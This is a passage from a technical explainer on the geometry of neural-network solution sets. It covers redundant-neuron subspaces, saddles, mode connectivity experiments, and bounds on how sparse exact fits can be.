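Şimşek and colleagues also prove that these subspaces make up all of M under two conditions. The network has to match the target function on the whole input space, which amounts to having infinitely many examples, and the activation has to satisfy a technical condition that rules out coincidences like the one for tanh. The standard sigmoid fails this technical condition because φ(z) + φ(−z) = 1 for every z, so four suitably chosen neurons can cancel exactly.

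The theorem was tested on 50 trained networks of width ten. Their labels came from a network with four hidden neurons, evaluated on a grid of 1,681 points. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the original four or a spare. Among the spares, 34 had an output weight of zero, and 54 were in pairs whose output weights cancelled. Every network could therefore be pruned back to four neurons. However, a network of width ten has only 30 weights here, far fewer than the 1,681 equations, so it could not have fitted arbitrary labels. The experiment supports the theorem in the setting closest to infinite data, but is much weaker evidence about networks with more weights than equations.

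### Solutions and saddles

A narrower network can't fit the data, but it still has critical points, where the gradient is zero and the loss is not. Duplicating its neurons turns these into critical points of the wider network. Adding spare neurons usually doesn't, because changing a spare's output weight would reduce some of the remaining error, so the gradient is not zero. A critical point of a q-neuron network therefore gives G(q, m) subspaces of critical points at width m, compared with T(r, m) subspaces of solutions.

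Which number is larger depends on how many extra neurons there are. Let m = r + h. For large r and fixed h, each critical point of a network with t neurons too few gives about

rᵗ / (2ᵗ·(h + 1)·(h + 2)·…·(h + t))

times as many subspaces as the solutions do. For r = 30 and one extra neuron, the exact formulas give a ratio of 6.6 for each critical point of a 29-neuron network and about 30 for each one of a 28-neuron network. In a very wide network the solutions win. Şimşek and colleagues show that the ratio of all these critical subspaces to solution subspaces is then at most ((r − 1)/r)ᵐ, which is about 0.00004 for r = 30 and m = 300.

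The bound assumes that the narrower networks have few distinct critical points, and that the network with r − 1 neurons has only one. That seems optimistic, but the number of such points doesn't depend on m, so the ratio should still go to zero as the network gets wider.

In their experiments with the four-neuron target, networks of width 5 reached an exact fit from only some of 50 random starting points, while networks of width 45 did so consistently. The counts of each kind of subspace are consistent with this result but explain it only weakly, because all of these subspaces have zero volume in weight space and their number doesn't determine how many starting points lead to each kind.

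It is also not quite right to think of all the critical subspaces as saddles. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, work out what happens for smooth activations and finite data when one splits a neuron at a critical point. They call the resulting subspace a plateau, since the loss is the same everywhere on it. If the original point was a saddle, the whole plateau consists of saddles. If it was a local minimum with nonzero loss, the outcome depends on a matrix that they call the inner Hessian,

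H = v·Σᵢ eᵢ·φ″(u·xᵢ)·xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where (u, v) are the weights of the neuron and eᵢ is the error on example i.

The reason is easiest to see with two copies of a neuron, whose output weights are λv and (1 − λ)v. If the incoming weights of the first copy change by d/λ and those of the second by −d/(1 − λ), the first-order changes to the output cancel, and the second-order changes alter the loss by about dᵀHd / (2λ(1 − λ)).

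Suppose H is positive definite, so dᵀHd is positive for every nonzero d. If λ is between 0 and 1, the loss goes up and the point is still a local minimum. If λ is outside that range, the loss goes down and the point is a saddle. If H is negative definite, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are saddles and those with λ outside that range are local minima. If H has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every point on the plateau is a saddle. So a wider network can keep some of the bad local minima of a narrower one, but the same plateau usually also contains saddles, from which the loss can decrease. At an exact fit every eᵢ is zero, so H is zero, and any split gives another exact fit.

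Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, found something similar for ReLU networks. They fix all output weights at 1, average the loss over all inputs from a normal distribution, and take the labels from r neurons whose incoming weights are perpendicular unit vectors. They prove that at every global minimum, each trained neuron's incoming weights are a non-negative multiple of those of one original neuron, and the multiples for each original neuron add up to 1. A trained network with r neurons therefore has r! isolated global minima, and a larger one has a continuum of them. Neurons can be split by rescaling here, because a ReLU neuron with incoming weights u computes the same function as the sum of two neurons with incoming weights 0.3u and 0.7u.

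They also prove that every bad local minimum has a neuron that one can split to get a saddle, provided the network has at most r neurons and the lengths of its incoming weight vectors add up to at most r. They couldn't prove that the condition on the lengths always holds. But they ran gradient descent at least 500 times for each r from 6 to 100, and every local minimum they found satisfied it.

### Where deleted neurons sit

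Suppose that only r neurons of a wide network contribute to its output, and the other s have been deleted by setting all their weights to zero. The deleted neurons have identical incoming weights and zero output weights. They meet the conditions for every way of grouping these neurons, so the network lies on B(s) subspaces, where B(s) is 2 for two deleted neurons, 5 for three and 115,975 for ten. In the setting of Şimşek and colleagues, a network with at least two deleted neurons is therefore a singular point of M. With only one deleted neuron, the network lies on a single subspace, but changing that neuron's incoming weights to match those of a working neuron moves the network to a point where subspaces cross, without changing its function along the way.

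Weight sparsity has no such connection to singular points. A network can have most of its incoming weights at zero and still be irreducible, as long as every neuron does something different from the others.

These crossings also don't give different sparse networks, because all the subspaces come from the same r neurons. Different sparse networks exist only if the uniqueness assumption fails. For example, the XOR problem has two quite different two-neuron ReLU solutions, and each would generate its own family of subspaces in a wider network.

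### Finite data and generic labels

For any data, if a small network fits the examples, then every subspace built from it lies in M, because all points in the subspace compute the same function. For some data, though, M may also contain other points, and then the crossings may not be singular.

*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) follows the T(1, 2) case as the number of examples grows. The network has two inputs and two neurons with exponential activation, so D = 6, and the labels come from a single neuron of the same kind. The three subspaces are a line, where both neurons are copies, and two planes, on each of which one neuron is a spare.

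With three examples, a single neuron has as many weights as there are equations. If the inputs do not lie on one line, the Jacobian has rank 3 everywhere on the line and the planes, so M is a smooth three-dimensional surface around them. Most nearby solutions compute other functions.

With four examples, the theorem predicts that M has dimension 2. Luo and colleagues show that the planes now separate from the other solutions, meaning that for each plane, some region of weight space contains part of it and no other exact fits. The line separates only with five examples. The network then still has more weights than equations, and the theorem predicts a curve, but M contains two whole planes and has singular points where the line crosses them. This doesn't contradict Cooper, because five labels that come from one neuron with three weights are exceptional. After almost any small change to the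 labels, one neuron can no longer fit them, and the planes disappear from M. With six or more examples, Luo and colleagues expect no solutions outside the three subspaces.

For generic labels, then, M has no singular points, even where some neurons are redundant. A smaller network can fit such labels only if it has at least N weights, and even then its solutions are usually not unique. With two inputs and one output, each neuron has three weights, so a network needs at least 34 neurons, which have 102 weights, to fit 100 examples. If 34 are enough, their solutions form a two-dimensional surface, because 102 − 100 = 2.

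In a network with 35 neurons, M has dimension 5. The solutions where neuron 35 has output weight zero form a four-dimensional subset of M, with two dimensions from the 34-neuron network and two from neuron 35's incoming weights. M is smooth at these solutions. Neuron-sparse solutions therefore exist for generic labels, but only down to about N weights.

Real labels are probably somewhere in between. If a small network fits a dataset almost exactly with far fewer than N weights, the subspaces built from it have low loss but are not part of M. M might then look roughly like the hyperbola u·v = 0.0001, which is smooth but hard to tell from the cross u·v = 0 at distances much greater than 0.014 from the origin.

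## Whether all the solutions are connected

The hyperbola u·v = 1 has two branches, so a smooth solution set can consist of separate pieces. If the zero-loss set M of a large network did too, two training runs could end on different pieces, and no amount of movement along M would lead from one to the other. A set is connected if one can travel between any two of its points without leaving it. People who say that a network's solutions are connected can mean any of four things:

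- M is connected.
- For every number c, the weight settings with a loss of at most c form a connected set. Mathematicians call this a sublevel set.
- A curve of low loss joins two networks that came out of separate training runs. This is mode connectivity.
- The straight line between two such networks has low loss. This is linear mode connectivity.

Statements about M and the sublevel sets cover every weight setting in those sets, including ones that no training run would reach. Mode connectivity concerns only trained networks, and the "low" loss along the paths between them is in practice small but positive.

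M can be connected when a sublevel set is not. A separate valley whose lowest point has a loss of 0.3 adds a second piece to the sublevel set for c = 0.3 and leaves M unchanged. The opposite can also happen. The function

L(x, y) = (x² − 1)² / (1 + y²)

is zero on the two parallel lines x = 1 and x = −1. Crossing from one line to the other means passing through x = 0, where the loss is 1/(1 + y²). Far enough out, the crossing costs less than any positive number you choose, but it is never free. So every sublevel set with c above zero is connected, and M is not. A search that finds paths with lower and lower loss therefore cannot prove that M is connected.

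### What a second neuron changes

With a single neuron and the condition u·v = 1, the solutions form two separate branches. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must pass through u = 0, where the prediction is 0 and the loss is ½.

In the four-weight example, the path

(cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t), with t going from 0 to π,

leads from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0). The prediction is cos²t + sin²t = 1 all the way, so the loss stays at zero. Halfway along, the path passes through (0, 0, 1, 1). Neuron 2 does all the work at that point, and neuron 1 can change sign at no cost.

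The whole of M is connected in this example. For any incoming weights (u1, u2) other than (0, 0), the output weights that fit the example form a line, which moves smoothly as u1 and u2 change. M therefore has as many pieces as the set of allowed incoming weights. That set is a plane with the origin removed, which is connected. If the network had only one neuron, the set would be a line with the origin removed, which has two pieces.

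The straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1) leaves M. At its midpoint, (½, ½, ½, ½), the prediction is ½ and the loss is 1/8. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, define the loss barrier between two networks A and B as the largest value of

L(tA + (1 − t)B) − t·L(A) − (1 − t)·L(B)

for t between 0 and 1. Both ends have zero loss here, so the barrier is 1/8. These two solutions are the same network with its neurons swapped. If we reorder the neurons of one of them first, the points coincide and there is no barrier.

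### Proofs that need width

Zhao and colleagues also count the connected pieces of M for the linear networks of the previous section, but with l weight matrices of size h × h instead of two. In an exact fit, every matrix has to be invertible, and the first l − 1 matrices determine the last one. The determinant of an invertible matrix is positive or negative, and it can't change sign continuously without passing through zero, where the matrix stops being invertible. Each of the l − 1 free matrices can have a determinant of either sign, so M has 2^(l−1) pieces for any h.

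Swapping two neurons flips the sign of a determinant, so if h is at least 2, any two solutions are connected after a suitable reordering of the neurons. In a network with two weight matrices, adding one hidden neuron also connects the two pieces of the solution set, for the same reason that a plane stays connected when a point is removed.

The architecture also affects how many pieces M has. With three layers of one weight each, the condition w1·w2·w3 = 1 allows any nonzero w1 and w2. The axes cut the (w1, w2) plane into four quadrants, so M has four pieces. A skip connection, which adds the input of some layers to their output, can turn the condition into (w1·w2 + 1)·w3 = 1. This excludes only the hyperbola w1·w2 = −1, which cuts the plane into three regions, so M has three pieces.

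For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer and at least 2n neurons, where n is the number of examples, there is a short proof, valid for any activation, that M and all the sublevel sets are connected.

1. The outputs of a neuron on the training data are a list of n numbers, and at most n such lists can be linearly independent. So n of A's neurons are enough to reproduce A's outputs on the training data. Move A's output weights in a straight line to values that use only those neurons. The outputs on the training data don't change on the way, because they depend linearly on the output weights.
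2. The other neurons of A now have output weight zero, so their incoming weights can change freely. Reduce B to n working neurons in the same way, and give their incoming weights to n idle neurons of A.
3. Turn down the output weights of A's original neurons to zero while turning up those of the copied ones. The network's outputs move in a straight line from those of A to those of B. Squared error is convex in the outputs, so the loss never exceeds the larger of the two losses.
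4. The result is the reduced B, possibly with its neurons in the wrong order. At least half of the neurons are idle, so one can sort the rest by copying each into an idle place and shifting its output weight there.

If A and B both fit the data exactly, the loss is zero throughout. The two XOR solutions from the first section are an example. Each uses two neurons, so a network with four neurons has room for both:

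(1 − s)·[relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)] + s·[relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1)]

This network fits all four XOR examples for every s. Its output at (½, ½), which is not a training example, is s, so moving along M gradually changes the function from one solution to the other.

Nguyen proved a version for deeper networks in 2019, which Zhao and colleagues summarise. Every sublevel set is connected if the activation is piecewise linear, the first hidden layer has more than 2n neurons and no later layer is wider than the one before it. Nguyen later lowered the requirement for the first layer to n + 1. Connectedness also means that, when an exact fit exists, a path leads to it from any weight setting without the loss ever rising above its starting value, though gradient descent may not find that path. For MNIST, even the lower requirement means 60,001 neurons in the first layer, about 80 times the 755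 at which the number of weights reaches the number of equations.

The short proof only requires that each network can do without half of its neurons. A trained network can have this property, at least approximately, with far fewer than 2n neurons. Roughly speaking, a network is dropout stable if its loss stays low when one deletes half of the neurons in each hidden layer and rescales the others. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved in 2019 that a path of straight segments, with low loss throughout, joins any two dropout-stable ReLU networks. Shevchenko and Mondelli then showed that solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, become more dropout stable as networks get wider. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli weakened the condition further in 2021, with a bound on the barrier that depends on how well sparse subnetworks perform after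 more optimisation. These results all concern low loss, so if deleting the neurons raises the loss at all, the path from the proof does not stay in M.

Şimşek and colleagues give the smallest width condition. They assume that the smallest network that fits the data is unique up to reordering its neurons, and show that one extra neuron per layer is then enough to connect all the orderings. The route through the two crossings in the previous section is the simplest case. The result only connects reordered copies of the same network, so it doesn't cover solutions as different as the two for XOR.

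### Solutions that stay apart

M can be disconnected even when there are more weights than equations. For example, a network of two ReLU neurons without constant terms, fitted to the inputs 1 and −1, both with label 1, has four weights and two equations to satisfy. Each neuron can respond to only one of the two inputs, so one neuron must have a positive incoming weight and the other a negative one. M therefore consists of two separate two-dimensional surfaces, one for each assignment. On any path between them, the incoming weight of neuron 1 passes through zero. At that point neuron 1 outputs zero on both inputs and neuron 2 responds to at most one of them, so the error on at least one input is 1 and the loss is at least ½.

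Reordering the neurons would join these two surfaces, but it isn't enough in a larger version. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses d input coordinates and 2d examples that come in opposite pairs, x and −x. Two neurons have 2d + 2 weights, two more than the number of equations. Each neuron can respond to only one member of each pair, so the two neurons have to divide every pair between them. If all the labels are positive, each of the 2ᵈ ways of doing this gives a separate piece of M. Swapping the neurons joins these pieces only in twos, leaving 2^(d−1) pieces that no reordering can join.

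Zhang and colleagues apply this construction to two popular training methods, AdamW and Muon. If training with weight decay converges, AdamW ends at a solution whose largest weight is below some limit, while Muon ends at one with a limit on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. For suitable inputs and limits, every solution AdamW can reach lies in a different piece of M from every solution Muon can reach. The loss is at least ½ somewhere on any path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution.

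The separation disappears in wide networks, where even the solutions within one method's limit form a connected set. Zhang and colleagues prove this for Muon in networks with one hidden ReLU layer of at least 4P neurons, where P is the number of on/off patterns a neuron can have across the training inputs. With 100 generic examples in two dimensions, P is about 200, so about 800 neurons are enough. P grows quickly with input dimension.

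Examples like these are used to argue against the general claim that the global minima of overparameterised networks form a single connected ridge. If a network with two neurons has to output both relu(x1) and relu(x2), either neuron can compute either function, and no path of exact solutions connects the two arrangements. The usual reply is that the claim is only about networks with spare capacity. Adding a third neuron connects the arrangements, since it can take over one function while the other two neurons are changed. But if the task needs all three neurons, the solutions are disconnected again. So the claim depends heavily on what "sufficiently overparameterised" means, and a definition strict enough to make it a theorem may require a network far larger than its task needs. The most capable AI systems probably won't be that large compared with the real world.

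Defenders answer that trained networks have spare capacity, because one can usually delete most of their weights and keep most of their accuracy. This is a fairly good argument for low-loss paths, but a weaker one for paths within M, because a network with fewer than about N weights cannot fit generic labels exactly.

### Searching for paths between trained networks

In 2018, Draxler and colleagues looked for low-loss paths between trained image classifiers, as did Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues. Draxler's method, AutoNEB, places a series of networks along the straight line between two trained networks, then trains them until the path bends around the regions of high loss. Garipov's method trains the control points of a simple curve to reduce the average loss along it. Both groups reported paths between networks trained on CIFAR-10 along which the training loss never rose much above 0.03.

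These results now look less solid than their reputation suggests. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found a bug in Garipov's training script that restricted the experiments to networks already close together. Garipov's pair of networks for ImageNet had also started from the same pretrained model. Tian and colleagues ran AutoNEB four times with the original code and settings, and the highest loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on this task and a well-trained one about 0.01. Tian's group had a rival method to promote, but Draxler and colleagues had themselves reported that AutoNEB doesn't always succeed.

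The rival method, Low-Loss Path Finding, walks from one network to the other in thousands of small steps:

1. Move the weights of one layer slightly towards the destination.
2. Rescale them to their original spread, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them.
3. Train for a few steps until the loss is low again, and rescale once more.

After repeating this many times, the method adds the next layer, in the order data flows through the network. Moving all the layers at once works for a small digit classifier but fails for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. For ResNet-18 and two other architectures on CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues repeated the search at least ten times with different pairs of networks, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 every time. The method also joined networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, after shrinking one network's weights to the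 scale of the other's.

The output is a list of separate points, so the loss could jump between them. Tian and colleagues checked 50 positions between each pair of neighbouring points on several paths and found no jumps.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the method to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and to a small model that matches images with captions. They changed the order of the layers and used a different optimiser for the training steps. Joining one pair of networks of each kind took 59 and 77 hours on a single graphics processor. A few layers did not quite reach the destination, but for the diffusion model the loss along the straight line across the remaining gap was at most 0.038.

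| Networks | Search method | Highest training loss on the path |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | AutoNEB, as published in 2018 | 0.03 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | AutoNEB, four reruns by Tian and colleagues | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Low-Loss Path Finding, after extra tuning | below 0.006 |
| Diffusion model, flower photographs | AutoNEB | 0.17 |
| Diffusion model, flower photographs | Yao and colleagues | 0.03 |
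| Image-caption model | AutoNEB | 6.69 |
| Image-caption model | Yao and colleagues | 0.09 |

The AutoNEB runs on the last two models took less computing time, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, the table shows that failing to find a path is poor evidence that none exists.

Successful searches are evidence about sublevel sets with a small positive c. None of the paths they found lies in M, because the classifiers use cross-entropy, for which M is empty. Even under squared error, some of the classifiers would have fewer weights than equations. ResNet-20, for example, has about 270,000 weights, while CIFAR-10 gives 500,000 equations. Low-loss paths may still exist in such cases.

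A path also doesn't show the dimension of the low-loss region around it. In *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025) train curves with several control points and note that only a small part of the affine space spanned by those points has low loss. The circular path in the four-weight example is similar. It lies in the plane of points (a, a, b, b), where the prediction is a² + b², so the only exact solutions in that plane are on the circle, even though M has three dimensions.

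Networks on a path of low training loss can also perform differently on other measures. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the test loss rose along the path. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of 41 points on the diffusion model's path, and the images from the middle were generally worse than those from the ends.

A path between two trained networks is evidence only about the kind of solutions that their training method finds. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four small networks on MNIST with SGD and with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of the curvature to choose its steps. For each set of solutions, they picked 300 random pairs and searched for a path between each pair made of the straight line plus ten sine waves. The loss barriers were lower between SGD solutions than between quasi-Newton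 solutions in three of the four networks. The exception was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. The quasi-Newton solutions had lower training losses but were further apart. The search allowed only a limited family of curves, so the measured barriers are upper limits on the true ones.

Tian and colleagues suggest that all solutions SGD finds may lie in a single connected low-loss region, regardless of the random seed or training settings. They add that no existing theory supports this for the architectures they studied.

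### When a straight line is enough

The straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a high loss barrier, although it often has low loss for small networks on MNIST. Yao and colleagues name two situations in which the line tends to have low loss for larger networks. The first is when the networks share their early training. Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that if one trains a network briefly, copies it and trains the two copies separately, the line between the results often has low loss. The second is after matching, which means reordering the neurons of one network to line up with similar neurons in the other. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that all SGD solutions are linearly connected after such a reordering, and Ferbach and colleagues later proved that this holds with high probability for wide two-layer networks.

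The conjecture cannot extend to all of M, because rescaling creates barriers that reordering does not remove. In the four-weight example, the midpoint of the line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (100, 1/100, 0, 0) is (50.5, 0.505, 0, 0), where the prediction is about 25.5 and the loss about 300. Zhao and colleagues prove that in networks with this kind of rescaling the barrier can be arbitrarily large, even between points in the same piece of M. If the weights are bounded, so is the barrier between rescaled copies of a solution. Training tends to end at moderate weights, which is one plausible reason why barriers along straight lines are smaller in practice than the theorem allows.

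Zhao and colleagues also show that a straight line stays close to M if M is not too curved. If a curve in M has curvature at most κ and its ends are a distance d apart, the line between the ends stays within roughly κd²/8 of M, as long as κd is small. The exact version of the bound is

(1/κ)·(1 − √(1 − (κd/2)²)).

The path from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1) is an arc of a circle with radius √2, so κ = 1/√2 and d = 2. The bound gives 0.41, which is exactly the distance from the midpoint (½, ½, ½, ½) to M.

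For transformers, the architecture behind large language models, matching the neurons is not enough. Transformers also contain attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors. Reordering the heads leaves the network's function unchanged. So does transforming a head's queries by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the keys, or doing the same for another pair of matrices that produces the head's output. Tran and colleagues prove that there is much less freedom to transform the queries and keys in models with rotary position encoding. This encoding rotates them by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the transformation has to be compatible with the rotations. For a head with 64 dimensions, the transformation then has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096, so there are far fewer equivalent copies to match.

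Zhang and colleagues tried matching on GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, which they trained from scratch on five text collections. They aligned the neurons, the attention heads and the vectors that pass between layers, and measured the barrier in validation loss between models trained with the same optimiser. The barrier averaged between 0.18 and 0.45 along a straight line, depending on the texts and the optimiser. It fell to between 0.01 and 0.06 when the path had a single trained bend.

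A bent path also joined a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, in a slightly larger version of GPT-2. The two models had losses of 3.51 and 3.48, and the five reported points between them had losses from 3.52 to 3.55. Along the path, the weight matrices changed gradually from AdamW's typical form, in which a few directions dominate, to Muon's, which is more even. In tiny networks, the two optimisers can reach solutions in separate pieces of M, but these larger models seem to lie in one region of similar loss. That loss is far from zero, so the experiment has no bearing on whether M is connected.

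One can also try to make matching unnecessary by giving each neuron a fixed role in advance, for example by freezing a random selection of the weights at the same random values in every training run. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this sometimes fails. Freezing weights rules out exact swaps of neurons, but the real inputs to a layer usually vary in only a few directions. A neuron that receives no input from one pixel can often compensate by using the neighbouring pixels, so it can still take over another neuron's role. But if every exchange of roles would require much larger weights, separate training runs tend to give each neuron the same role, and one can then average the networks without matching them first.

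## Whether a large solution set must contain sparse solutions

The argument that M must contain many different sparse solutions goes like this:

1. M has dimension D − N.
2. Choosing s weights that may be nonzero and setting the rest to zero gives a flat subspace of dimension s.
3. Two sets in a D-dimensional space should meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, and the overlap should have the sum of their dimensions minus D. Here that is (D − N) + s − D = s − N.
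4. So every support of at least N weights should contain exact fits, and there are "D choose s" supports of size s.

For the MNIST network with 1,000 hidden neurons, where D is 795,010 and N is 600,000, the number of supports with 600,000 weights has more than 190,000 digits. Reordering the neurons accounts for only about 2,600 of those digits, so nearly all of these sparse networks would differ from each other by more than the order of their neurons.

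The weak point is step 3, which holds for flat sets in general position but not for curved ones.

### Linear equations

For linear equations the argument is correct. Take

x1 + x3 + x4 = 2
x2 + x3 + 2·x4 = 3.

There are four unknowns and two equations, so the solutions form a plane in four-dimensional space. With s = 2 the expected overlap has dimension 0, so each of the six pairs of unknowns should give a single solution:

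| Nonzero entries | Solution (x1, x2, x3, x4) |
|---|---|
| x1, x2 | (2, 3, 0, 0) |
| x1, x3 | (−1, 0, 3, 0) |
| x1, x4 | (½, 0, 0, 1½) |
| x2, x3 | (0, 1, 2, 0) |
| x2, x4 | (0, −1, 0, 2) |
| x3, x4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Each pair of unknowns gives a solution because its two columns of coefficients are linearly independent, so the two equations determine both values. With N equations in D unknowns and random coefficients, any N columns are independent with probability one, and there are "D choose N" solutions with N nonzero entries. For 10 equations in 20 unknowns, there are 184,756 such solutions.

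Solutions quickly become scarce as the number of nonzero entries falls below N. The system above has none with a single nonzero entry. If both right-hand sides were 2, it would have exactly one, with x3 = 2. More generally, suppose two solutions have at most N/2 nonzero entries each. Their difference has at most N nonzero entries and solves the equations with zeros on the right. If every set of N columns is linearly independent, this difference must be zero, so the two solutions are the same. So even a linear system can have an enormous number of solutions with N nonzero entries but at most one with N/2 or fewer. *Compressed sensing*, the reconstruction of a sparse signal from few measurements, relies on this kind of uniqueness, as *More is Less* (2021) describes.

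### Curved sets can miss the axes

The hyperbola u·v = 1 never meets the u axis, because the product is zero everywhere on the axis, although by the counting argument they should meet in a point, since each has dimension 1. For a chain of D layers with one weight each, the solution set w1·w2·…·wD = 1 has dimension D − 1, but no weight can be zero at any of its points. A solution set can therefore have arbitrarily high dimension and contain no sparse solutions.

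When a support meets M, the predicted dimension is usually right. Setting the weights outside the support to zero leaves a smaller network, and Cooper's theorem applies to that network too if it has more than N weights. For almost all labels, the exact fits on a given support therefore form a manifold of dimension s − N, or there are none, a possibility the counting argument leaves out.

In the four-weight example, only two of the six pairs of weights can fit the target. The pairs (u1, v1) and (u2, v2) each give a hyperbola, which has the predicted dimension 2 − 1 = 1. With any other pair the network outputs 0, because the pair either deletes a whole layer (keeping only u1 and u2, or only v1 and v2) or leaves each neuron connected on only one side (keeping only u1 and v2, or only v1 and u2). The two pairs that work give the same network with its neurons swapped, so up to reordering there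 is one family of sparse solutions rather than the six the argument implies.

The trouble arises because setting a weight to zero cuts a connection. If three of the weights are instead frozen at nonzero values, the fourth can fit the target by itself, for example with u1 = (1 − u2·v2)/v1. This gives four solutions with one adjustable weight each, as in the linear case.

### Wide networks do have many sparse fits

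A large solution set need not contain sparse solutions, but they can exist when a network has enough spare neurons. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 100 tanh neurons and one output, with its incoming weights and constant terms fixed at random values, and is trained on 50 distinct inputs. The equations for the output weights are linear, and with probability one any 50 neurons are enough to fit any labels. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 neurons, and for almost all labels each choice gives a different function with nonzero output weights on all 50.

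These solutions use few neurons, but each of those neurons still has all its incoming weights. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer of at least n ReLU neurons, the sparsest exact fits use at most n neurons.

A second hidden layer allows far fewer weights. Cooper's construction, which projects the inputs onto a line and gives n neurons one threshold each, then takes

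- p + 1 weights for the projection, where p is the number of input coordinates,
- 2n weights for the connections to the n neurons and their thresholds,
- kn output weights.

For MNIST, this construction uses 720,785 nonzero weights in total and can fit any labels. The projection doesn't need every pixel, and each set of pixels that is enough to distinguish the images gives a different set of nonzero weights. So a network with 60,000 neurons in its last hidden layer has many different weight-sparse solutions. The construction doesn't show that the network with only 1,000 hidden neurons has sparse solutions.

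### No exact fit with fewer than N nonzero weights

That total is only 1.2 times the number of equations, N, and for almost all labels no network can fit the data with fewer than N nonzero weights. A support of s weights defines a smaller network, and if s is less than N, the lists of labels it can fit have zero volume in N-dimensional space. This also holds for ReLU networks, because the corners in their output don't affect the argument. Since there are finitely many supports, all the lists of labels that can be fitted with fewer than N nonzero weights together still have zero volume.

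So for almost all labels, every exact fit has at least N nonzero weights, however many supports there are. N nonzero weights may not be enough. In the four-weight example N is 1, but no single nonzero weight gives an exact fit.

The largest possible fraction of zeros is therefore 1 − N/D. In the MNIST network with 795,010 weights, at least 600,000 must be nonzero, so at most 195,010 (about 25%) can be zero. With 60,000 hidden neurons, the network has 47.7 million weights, and the same bound allows almost 99% zeros. So a high percentage of zeros may reflect the size of the starting network more than the size of the solution.

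People often delete 90% of the weights of much smaller networks without losing much accuracy. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the labels may be special or the pruned network may not have to fit them exactly.

### Special labels and looser goals

This bound, like Cooper's theorem, does not always apply to class labels. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) describes two constructions that exploit this. In 2021 Park and colleagues built a deep network of fixed width that memorises n well-separated points with about n^(2/3) weights. In 2025 Yang showed that a network of width W and depth L can memorise the labels of n evenly spaced inputs, with C possible labels, if W²L² is roughly n·log C.

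These networks probably aren't practical. For 60,000 examples, n^(2/3) is about 1,500, ignoring constant factors. Random digit labels for 60,000 images contain about 199,000 bits, so 1,500 weights would have to store about 130 bits each, but training normally uses 32 or fewer. At 32 bits per weight, a fixed support would need at least about 6,200 weights, which is about 1% of N.

When weights have finite precision, the number of supports matters because the choice of support can store information about the labels. Selecting 10% of 795,010 weights takes up to 373,000 bits, nearly twice the information in the random labels. *No Free Prune*, by Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), formalises this by defining the effective number of parameters as the number of nonzero weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the data, which measures how much one reveals about the other. For a mask that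 keeps s of D weights, the second term is at most log₂ of "D choose s". This bound is about 5.7 bits per surviving weight when the mask keeps 5% of the weights, and about 8 when it keeps 1%.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if a network fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, its output must change steeply somewhere, at a rate of at least roughly √(np/E), where E is the effective number of parameters. The theorem assumes high-dimensional inputs and bounded weights, and it ignores logarithmic factors. It implies that two equally sparse networks can differ in how smoothly they fit the data, depending on whether their masks were chosen using the data. This could plausibly explain why good sparse supports could exist but be hard to find in advance. The argument requires that pruning after training produces masks with high mutual information with the data, which Kumar and colleagues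 support with experiments but do not prove.

The other way around the bound is to accept a small loss. Labels that a sparse network cannot fit exactly may be within one part in a billion of labels that it can, and an error that small is negligible. The set of weights with a loss of at most ε also has volume, so it has the full dimension D. Counting dimensions would then predict that even a single point should meet the set, which is wrong. For low loss, the width of the set in each direction matters, rather than its dimension.

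### Training in a random subspace

The main experiments on this question use random subspaces instead of sparse ones. Li and colleagues trained in random subspaces through the starting point w₀, raised the dimension d until solutions appeared, and called the smallest d that worked the *intrinsic dimension*. For their system of ten linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, the intrinsic dimension was 10, as expected.

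They also tried 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, counting 90% accuracy as a solution. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. They concluded that every extra weight adds one dimension to the solution set. That matches the formula D − N, where adding weights also leaves the number of constraints, N, unchanged. But the intrinsic dimension was about 750, far below MNIST's hundreds of thousands of equations, so the experiment did not measure N.

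Random labels bring the two numbers closer. A network with 959,610 weights needed 190,000 dimensions to memorise 90% of 50,000 shuffled labels, or 3.8 dimensions per label. With only 5,000 examples it needed 90,000, or 18 per label. Li and colleagues suggest that the network reuses some of what it learns from one example to memorise others, though they say the best interpretation is not yet clear.

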